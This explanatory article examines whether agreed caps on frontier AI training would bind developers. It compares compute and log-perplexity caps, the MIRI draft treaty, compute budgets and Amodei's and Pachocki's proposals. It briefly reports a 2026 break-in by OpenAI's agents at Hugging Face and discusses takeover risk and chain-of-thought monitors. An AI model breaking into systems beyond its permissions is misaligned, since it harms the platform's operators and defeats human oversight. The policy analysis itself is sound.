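# Are Agreed Caps on Frontier AI Training Binding?

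## What does it mean for a cap on AI training to be binding?

A cap on frontier AI training is a limit that developers or governments agree not to exceed when they build the most capable AI models. It may restrict how much computing goes into a model or how capable the finished model may be. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies publicly supported slowing the field down, and some have since proposed shared limits to do this. Whether such a limit would bind anyone depends on what "binding" means, and perhaps also on whether the danger really changes at the chosen number.

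Suppose a developer has agreed with its competitors not to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computer chips perform. The developer now wants to train a model with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, one per cent over the cap. Its engineers see no reason to think this model would be more dangerous than one trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, and they may well be right. May the developer train it?

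### Four senses of "binding"

A cap is legally binding when it creates a duty that the law recognises, such as a developer's duty to stop training. Such a duty can exist even where no court can enforce it, as often happens between states. Whether a cap creates one depends largely on the form of the agreement. A statute or contract normally would, but a joint blog post might not.

The cap may also be morally binding, even if it is not legally binding. People ordinarily think that a promise gives whoever makes it a reason to comply that does not depend on law or penalties. The harmlessness of the extra one per cent matters most to this moral question. If the cap was meant to protect safety, and the overrun makes nobody less safe, the developer can argue that it has respected the purpose of the promise. Its competitors can answer that they held back their own models because they expected it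 to stop at the agreed number, not wherever it judged safe.

The developer's duty to stop is separate from whether it will stop or whether anyone could make it stop. Companies sometimes keep limits they have no duty to keep, because they fear bad publicity or lack the chips to go further, and they sometimes break legal limits. A one per cent overrun would also be hard to detect from outside. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The range in days alone is about 10 per cent, ten times the overrun in dispute.

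Finally, economists call a constraint binding when it changes what someone does. A cap is constraining in this sense only if a party would otherwise have exceeded it. The imagined developer wants to exceed the cap, but a real one might not. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have changed how Anthropic trained most of its models that year, even if the company had formally agreed to it. The same cap can also constrain one party and not another. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their figures. If he is right, a cap on compute would constrain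 them before it constrained Anthropic.

The answer to one of these questions may affect the answers to the others, but it does not settle them. For instance, someone who expects every competitor to cheat may doubt that the promise still has any moral force.

### What a cap would measure

A "frontier model" usually means one at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the training procedure adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) explains that this later stage teaches models, among other things,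 to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful and honest assistants.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that all this takes. For pretraining there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs roughly twice as much again, so four more. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33.3 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

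6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

To reach 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer would train the same model on another 333 billion tokens. This exceeds the cap by only 1%, but it is still a lot of computation. Transformer equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. At that rate, the capped training run would take a laptop about three million years, and the overrun would take another 30,000.

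The formula has limits that matter when drafting a cap. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only that fraction. Reinforcement learning needs separate accounting, because much of its computation goes into generating the attempts that the procedure then scores. If an agreement failed to define which operations count, our developer could move part of the work to a stage that the cap does not cover and report 0.99 × 10^26 operations.

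Instead of compute, the parties could limit what a model is able to do. Such a capability cap needs a measure, and one candidate is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. It is a score for how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next; the score is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

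log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

where n is the number of tokens in the test. Lower is better, and a model that foresaw every token with certainty would score zero. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the 2022 model GPT-3.5 stands at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure as someone choosing evenly among 2.7 possible tokens (e^0.99 ≈ 2.7), and the newest models are choosing among fewer than 2.3. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so another company could not simply compare its own figures with these.

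### Caps, trigger thresholds and the numbers in current law

The training compute thresholds in two existing laws trigger duties for developers but do not cap training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about them before release and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

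Both are trigger thresholds, which developers may pass if they take on extra duties. If our developer had no agreement with its competitors, it could train at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP in California without breaking SB 53, provided it then did the required reporting. Stopping at the limit would let it avoid those duties in California but not the European ones, which apply from a tenth of that compute.

The distinction between a trigger threshold and a cap matters because a badly chosen number does more damage in a cap. If a trigger threshold is too low, some developers fill in forms for harmless models, and if it is too high, regulators aren't told about dangerous ones. McCandlish argues that 10^26 is too high, and blames reliance on it for leaving a serious incident of summer 2026, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, outside the rules. IT之家 adds that Anthropic,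 which had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, has since June recommended 10^25 for large developers. A cap that is too low prevents useful models that would have been safe, and one that is too high gives the parties false assurance.

A particular number might be the right cap because it marks a natural threshold, a point at which the danger changes sharply regardless of what anyone has agreed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has such a point in mind when he compares AI's growing ability to create better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If such a threshold happened to lie at 10^26 FLOP, the extra one per cent could be the most dangerous part of the training run, and the developer's argument would fail.

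The alternative is a conventional threshold, which matters because the parties chose it, though a nearby number would have served as well. Both legal triggers look conventional, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if danger changed at an exact power of ten. A conventional number can still be useful, because competitors who cannot agree on how dangerous a model is may still be able to agree on whether its training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. But the developer can still ask why it should stop there rather than one per cent later, since the number alone is not a safety reason.

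### How caps came under discussion in 2026

Proposals for caps grew out of a broader call for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. They warned that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development.

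The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Pachocki, Kaplan, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for the ability to slow down without requesting a slowdown or committing to any action, and their aims differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

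The word "pacing" has been used in more than one sense. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, a cap is nearly the whole policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. A company could meet that standard without accepting a numerical cap.

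Amodei published this essay on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with less and less human involvement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within nine hours. They agreed on a direction, but Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow". Anthropic committed to only one immediate step, admitting independent evaluators to its offices, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Limits on the rate of progress were to come later, through coordination among companies and governments. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found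 rare agreement on safety*, Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called coordination on that scale "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the accord contains no cap on training. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and no cap emerged from that meeting either. The White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates for appointing auditors and for reviews by company boards, the last of which is 31 January 2027.

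Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is the closest to the opening case. Under it, developers would commit not to cross common limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. In remarks reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman hoped that the field could agree on such limits and suggested that the companies could discuss them under the accord, which promises joint standards. But Pachocki named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, so other companies did not yet have a specific limit to accept or break.

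On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This is a real restraint, but the company chose it alone and may end it alone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI might surpass human intelligence. On 4 December Kaplan answered Pachocki for Anthropic. He published the company's own loss curve, welcomed work on shared measures and set out three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. He did not accept a limit on Anthropic's behalf, and no report up to 6 December 2026 shows leading developers or governments agreeing on one.

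## What caps have been proposed?

Several groups have proposed caps, but nobody has agreed to one. Some proposals would limit the size of each training run, others the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable, and others what the finished model can do. They also differ on who should take part, how to set the limit, who could change it and what should happen to a party that exceeds it. Most leave at least one of these points open.

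### A ceiling on each training run

The most complete proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states prohibit all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval and supervision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but could do smaller runs freely. Post-training, the further training of a model after pretraining, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using models of any size that predate the agreement, and could post-train them up to the 10^23 FLOP cap.

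By the pretraining formula, a model with 50 billion parameters and 3.33 trillion training tokens would just reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wants to train with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed that cap about a hundredfold, so the one per cent above 10^26 would not affect whether the run was allowed.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a practical reason for capping compute instead of capabilities, which are the actual concern. A developer can calculate the compute of a training run before the run starts, but learns what the model can do only once the model exists. By then, it may be too late to contain a dangerous model.

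MIRI acknowledges that its ceiling is a guess, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the ceiling far below the frontier models of the time, which it thought were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were somewhat behind the frontier, had taken about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

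MIRI also allowed for the one or two years it estimated a treaty would take to conclude. It cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three every year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. By the time the treaty took effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might do what had previously taken 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the range of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The ceiling is therefore less strict than it looks, and without further measures it would loosen every year. At a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to supervise its training.

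Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods, and to confine supervised runs to methods that existed before the agreement. They are not enthusiastic about restricting research, but they argue that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

A higher cap would make violators easier to catch, since a run on 100,000 chips is easier to notice than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a standard AI chip of 2025, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that these would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, they would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about a week. MIRI did not want to lower that threshold further, because hobbyists might then cross it by accident.

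The first parties would be the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council. As many other countries as possible would join later. A technical secretariat could change the thresholds by a set procedure. Two thirds of the council could also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. While the council had only its two founding members, both would have to vote in favor.

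A government that discovered a training run above the ceiling would have to stop it, report it and obtain approval before letting it resume. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, the members would respond first with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement yet.

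### A budget for capabilities research

A cap on the size of single training runs misses much of what makes AI better. Developers also try out new algorithms, generate training data and use their own models as programmers and researchers, and none of this requires a very large run. A compute budget covers all of this work together.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor confirm the figures, and then move some compute away from capabilities research. In its example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The remainder goes to safeguards or stands idle. Larsen and Dean count any work that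 makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer, but admit that there are many edge cases.

They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capabilities through recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. The length of the delay depends on how fast AI would have improved without the cap, when the cap starts, and how much of the supposedly harmless work improves capabilities anyway. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, made a disputable assumption about each of these when it modelled a similar scheme in August 2026. It used the median forecasts of two of its own researchers as baselines, assumed that the limits would begin once AI had fully automated programming, and assumed that safety research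 would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent of compute would.

Such a deep cut gains only a year because progress doesn't fall in proportion to compute. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up most of its compute loses fewer steps than one might expect. An individual training run would still slow in proportion. If a company put its whole capabilities budget into one run, training that took three months with 64 per cent of its chips would take nearly 13 months with 15 per cent.

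Another weakness of a percentage cap is that a company could make up for the smaller share by acquiring more chips. With a little over four times as many chips, it would have as much compute for capabilities research at 15 per cent as it used to have at 64 per cent. The cap would still slow the company down compared with what it could otherwise have done.

The 15 per cent figure represents a choice about how much delay the parties would accept, and the plan does not claim that 16 per cent would be dangerous. Its chart has a slider that runs from "Faster" to "Slower". Larsen and Dean think that a single year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place, such as MIRI's treaty. One company could adopt the budget alone to show that it was serious, several could adopt it together, or legislators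 could later make it compulsory. If the budget were voluntary, the immediate consequence of a breach would be its disclosure in the audited figures.

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed rules that the US government would impose without needing companies' agreement. The simplest is a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A more lasting option would require them to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. This leaves at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, a third of what Larsen and Dean's cap allows.

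To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, these rules would require companies to publish the results of that 25 per cent and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that used the 25 per cent to make its models more capable would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety research, which could make it less relevant to the models that matter most.

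An alternative to these floors is a rule that companies may use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The slower AI progress is, the less difference this rule makes, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly will therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to hardly constrain anyone.

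The last option, which the group considers ideal if done well, is to limit the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below, say, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That is extremely permissive compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1 per cent figure comes from a calculation about competition, not from a view about what risk is acceptable. The group supposed, for the sake of example, that AI development at full speed would bring a 75 per cent chance of irreversible takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent without letting China get ahead. Dividing the 40 per cent among three companies gave roughly 1 per cent each per month. The arithmetic is about right for a period of 18 months, over which three companies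 at that limit would together run a risk of about 42 per cent.

The argument for a risk limit also applies against a fixed compute budget. According to the AI Futures Project, a budget fixed at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. Its domestic scheme would therefore have the government measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that combines many benchmarks), and adjust the percentages over time.

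AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also make all AI research public, whereas the domestic rules require this only for safety research. Over such a long agreement, chips that nobody may use for capabilities research would pile up, and if the agreement collapsed, the race could restart at great speed. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

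### A limit on what models can do

Pachocki's proposal, described in his post for OpenAI, limits the result of training and lets developers choose the method. It would set several limits in sequence, and developers would move to the next one once monitoring had reached an agreed milestone. An example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

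He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks stop being informative as models improve. Most modern tests would reveal little about GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's day. Perplexity has stayed useful, and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell, although nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI began to solve major open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model scoring about 0.76.

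In the post, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity enters the range from 0.70 to 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He does not propose stopping there, so the range is not a first limit. Developers who wanted to stop before that range would have little room left, because the step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He thinks AI could bring a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027.

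A small overrun could matter more under this cap than under a cap on compute. One per cent more compute would barely change a model's log-perplexity. But log-perplexity has an unknown minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki warns that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so an overrun of 0.01 might matter more than it would have a few years earlier. He also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, which is presumably one reason he wants other measurements too.

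OpenAI has not said who would decide whether the proposal's monitoring milestone had been reached, or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit early. The first gap may be more serious, because if each developer could judge for itself whether monitoring was good enough, it could leave the agreement without admitting to a breach.

Amodei would have companies in democratic countries set limits, working with their governments. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that these limits could be capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain particular alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. A checkpoint works as a cap only until the developer obtains the certifications. The firm adds that companies could coordinate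 on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and then a broad slowdown or pause, which would be the hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could become much safer. The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit, unlike a missile cap, restricts only the rate of progress, so every party could eventually reach any level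 of capability.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from coordination towards law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing more generally. According to UA.News, he believes that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring risk assessments and audits but asks who would do the auditing and how it would be enforced. He suspects that a company could write a risk report that met the formal requirements while ignoring their purpose.

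The same limit can also have very different legal force depending on how the parties adopt it. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if they found any, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, only public pressure holds developers to the pause. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause. In a third, they submit to a single auditor and pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires the tests and the pause.

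### The case against any cap

President Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings soon after the first essay. He told reporters that negative forces were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. His administration has favoured light regulation in the hope that American AI will stay ahead of China's. The accord he signed two weeks later is consistent with this position, since it lets companies train whatever they like.

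The argument about China is strongest if one assumes that China would continue at the same speed while the US stopped. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why their treaty needs China from the start. Others believe China would slow down too, because its developers learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk puts China six or seven months behind, but says it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans so closely. The AI Futures Project likewise estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. On these figures, the US would lose part of its lead in a modest slowdown, but probably not all of it. It could lose the whole lead if it halted for several years.

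An agreement with China would remove the problem, but China may not want one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Amodei's support for restrictions on chip exports to China is unlikely to have helped.

The value of a short slowdown depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds that alignment will take many years to solve, so the US would need to pause AI research soon and then try very hard to reach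 a deal with China. Someone who accepted both Lifland's estimate and the administration's view of China could reasonably conclude that no achievable cap would last long enough to justify its drawbacks.

A slowdown could delay considerable benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, point out that AI could lead to new medical cures and abundant robotic labour. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their co-authors suggest that the government define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If AI passed that point, they suggest, the government should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. They are unsure whether even this would do more good than harm, since governments could implement it badly.

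Other critics deny that there is an emergency. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the writer Ramez Naam's argument that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, that further progress will take exponentially more money and compute, and that there is no sign of acceleration. The last point no longer looks tenable. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that progress had accelerated in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Naam's point about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss, because research could speed up for a while and still run into them later.

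Support for the employees' statement did not always mean support for a cap. Danny Sawyer, who signed despite his doubts about pacing, wanted a plan for a crisis, which one can want while hoping it is never used. It is also unclear how to set a cap. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers the idea of pacing to that of a pause. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that humans will lose control of AI on the current path, but knows of no good way to set or implement a cap on the rate of progress. MIRI and the AI Futures Project have drafted caps with specific numbers, but present those numbers as best guesses.

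Finally, some people distrust those who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, responded publicly to Amodei that a few powerful companies from one country should not decide how fast the technology may advance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic could easily afford new rules that could crush smaller competitors. This objection applies most to expensive audits and certificates. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would not affect a start-up that could never pay for such a run, although MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 might. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry should police itself. His argument counts against a private agreement between companies, but not against a cap that legislators impose.

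Anyone who thinks that some cap is worth having must still choose between designs that differ in more than their numbers:

| Proposal | What it limits | Parties | Basis for the number | Who could change it | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Each training run: 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | US and China, then other states | Cautious guess, far below the 2025 frontier | Technical secretariat; two thirds of the council for exemptions | Halt and report; then sanctions and possibly disruption |
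| Compute budget by Larsen and Dean | Capabilities research: for example, 15% of a company's compute | Companies, separately or together | How much delay the parties want | The companies, or legislators if it became law | Audited figures reveal it |
| Domestic rules by the AI Futures Project | Use of compute, age of the models that do AI research, or monthly risk | US companies, under US law | Forecasts, and the US lead over China | US government | Government penalties |
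| Perplexity limit by Pachocki of OpenAI | Log-perplexity and other measurements | Frontier developers | No number yet | The developers, after a monitoring milestone | None proposed |
| Checkpoints and speed limit by Amodei | Uncertified capabilities; pace of recursive self-improvement | Companies in democracies, then rival governments | For checkpoints, the capability that causes concern | Companies and governments | Under the US law he wants, a ban on release |

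## Is there a natural danger threshold that a cap could follow?

None of the proposed caps is set at a known danger threshold. Such a threshold might still exist, and if someone found it, the parties could set the cap there. For that to work, danger would have to rise sharply at some value of whatever the cap measures. That value would have to be about the same for every developer, stay there for the life of the agreement, and be found before a model crossed it. Training compute, log-perplexity and general capability scores all fall short of these conditions, though in different ways.

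### Training compute

Regulators had a good reason to start with compute. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, scale was for several years the main driver of capabilities, and "scaling laws" let governments roughly predict what a training run would produce from what went into it. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs. In a simple form, it is

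loss = E + A / C^b

where C is training compute, E is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the text in question, and A and b are constants estimated from data. This curve falls smoothly and has no special point. If b were 0.05, one per cent more compute would shrink the part of the loss above E by about 0.05 per cent, and it would take about a million times as much compute to halve it. On this formula, the developer who wants to train at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP has no reason to expect a different kind of model.

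The constants are also specific to a training method, and training methods change quickly. Transformer reports an estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Anthropic, as mentioned, trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

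METR's study of Anthropic supports the view that the size of training runs has become a poor guide to capability. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 key staff, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the findings that thezvi quotes, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute may have contributed as much to progress as it did before. A cap that only kept compute growing at its old rate would therefore not have prevented the acceleration.

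Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

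Better methods also loosen a fixed compute cap, as MIRI expected when it set its ceiling. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken

C × g^t

with the original methods. MIRI worked with a factor of about three. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated efficiency gains from benchmark results and arrived at figures higher than those of earlier research, though broadly consistent with them. If the factor is six, a run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP matches 6 × 10^26 FLOP of today's training after one year and 3.6 × 10^27 after two. To hold capabilities where they were, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP within those two years. This is only an average, of course. New methods arrive irregularly, and some may help large models more than small ones.

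At a sixfold yearly gain, methods improve by the disputed one per cent in about two days (ln 1.01 / ln 6 ≈ 0.0056 years). If a run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is too dangerous today, a run of 10^26 FLOP will be equally dangerous in about two days, and the cap will allow it. A natural danger threshold therefore could not stay at a fixed number of operations, even if it matched the cap when the parties signed. A compute cap is a conventional threshold that needs frequent revision.

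### Log-perplexity and the abilities that came with it

Log-perplexity, unlike compute, reflects improvements in training efficiency, at least in pretraining, because a more efficient method that makes the model a better predictor also lowers its log-perplexity. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute, though not necessarily the right one. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning trains the model to act on its abilities.

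The case for a natural threshold rests on what OpenAI's models could do at each level. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, made good use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, models gained what Pachocki, in a post for OpenAI, calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He recalls watching solutions to open problems appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

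OpenAI is close to the range of 0.70 to 0.68, where he expects more. 机器之心 gives scores of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, and 0.732 for a model still unreleased in November. Another drop of the same size would bring OpenAI to 0.703.

But Pachocki also writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the earlier capabilities would appear at those scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, goes further and says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. The new range is only an extrapolation from recent progress. Pachocki's forecast may well prove right, and it gives the parties a reason to be careful as they approach 0.70, but it does not show that danger begins between 0.70 and 0.69.

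The jumps are hard to locate, even in hindsight. OpenAI can only observe the models it trained, and there are gaps between their scores. If a model that scores 0.76 solves open problems and the one before it could not, the ability appeared somewhere between their scores.

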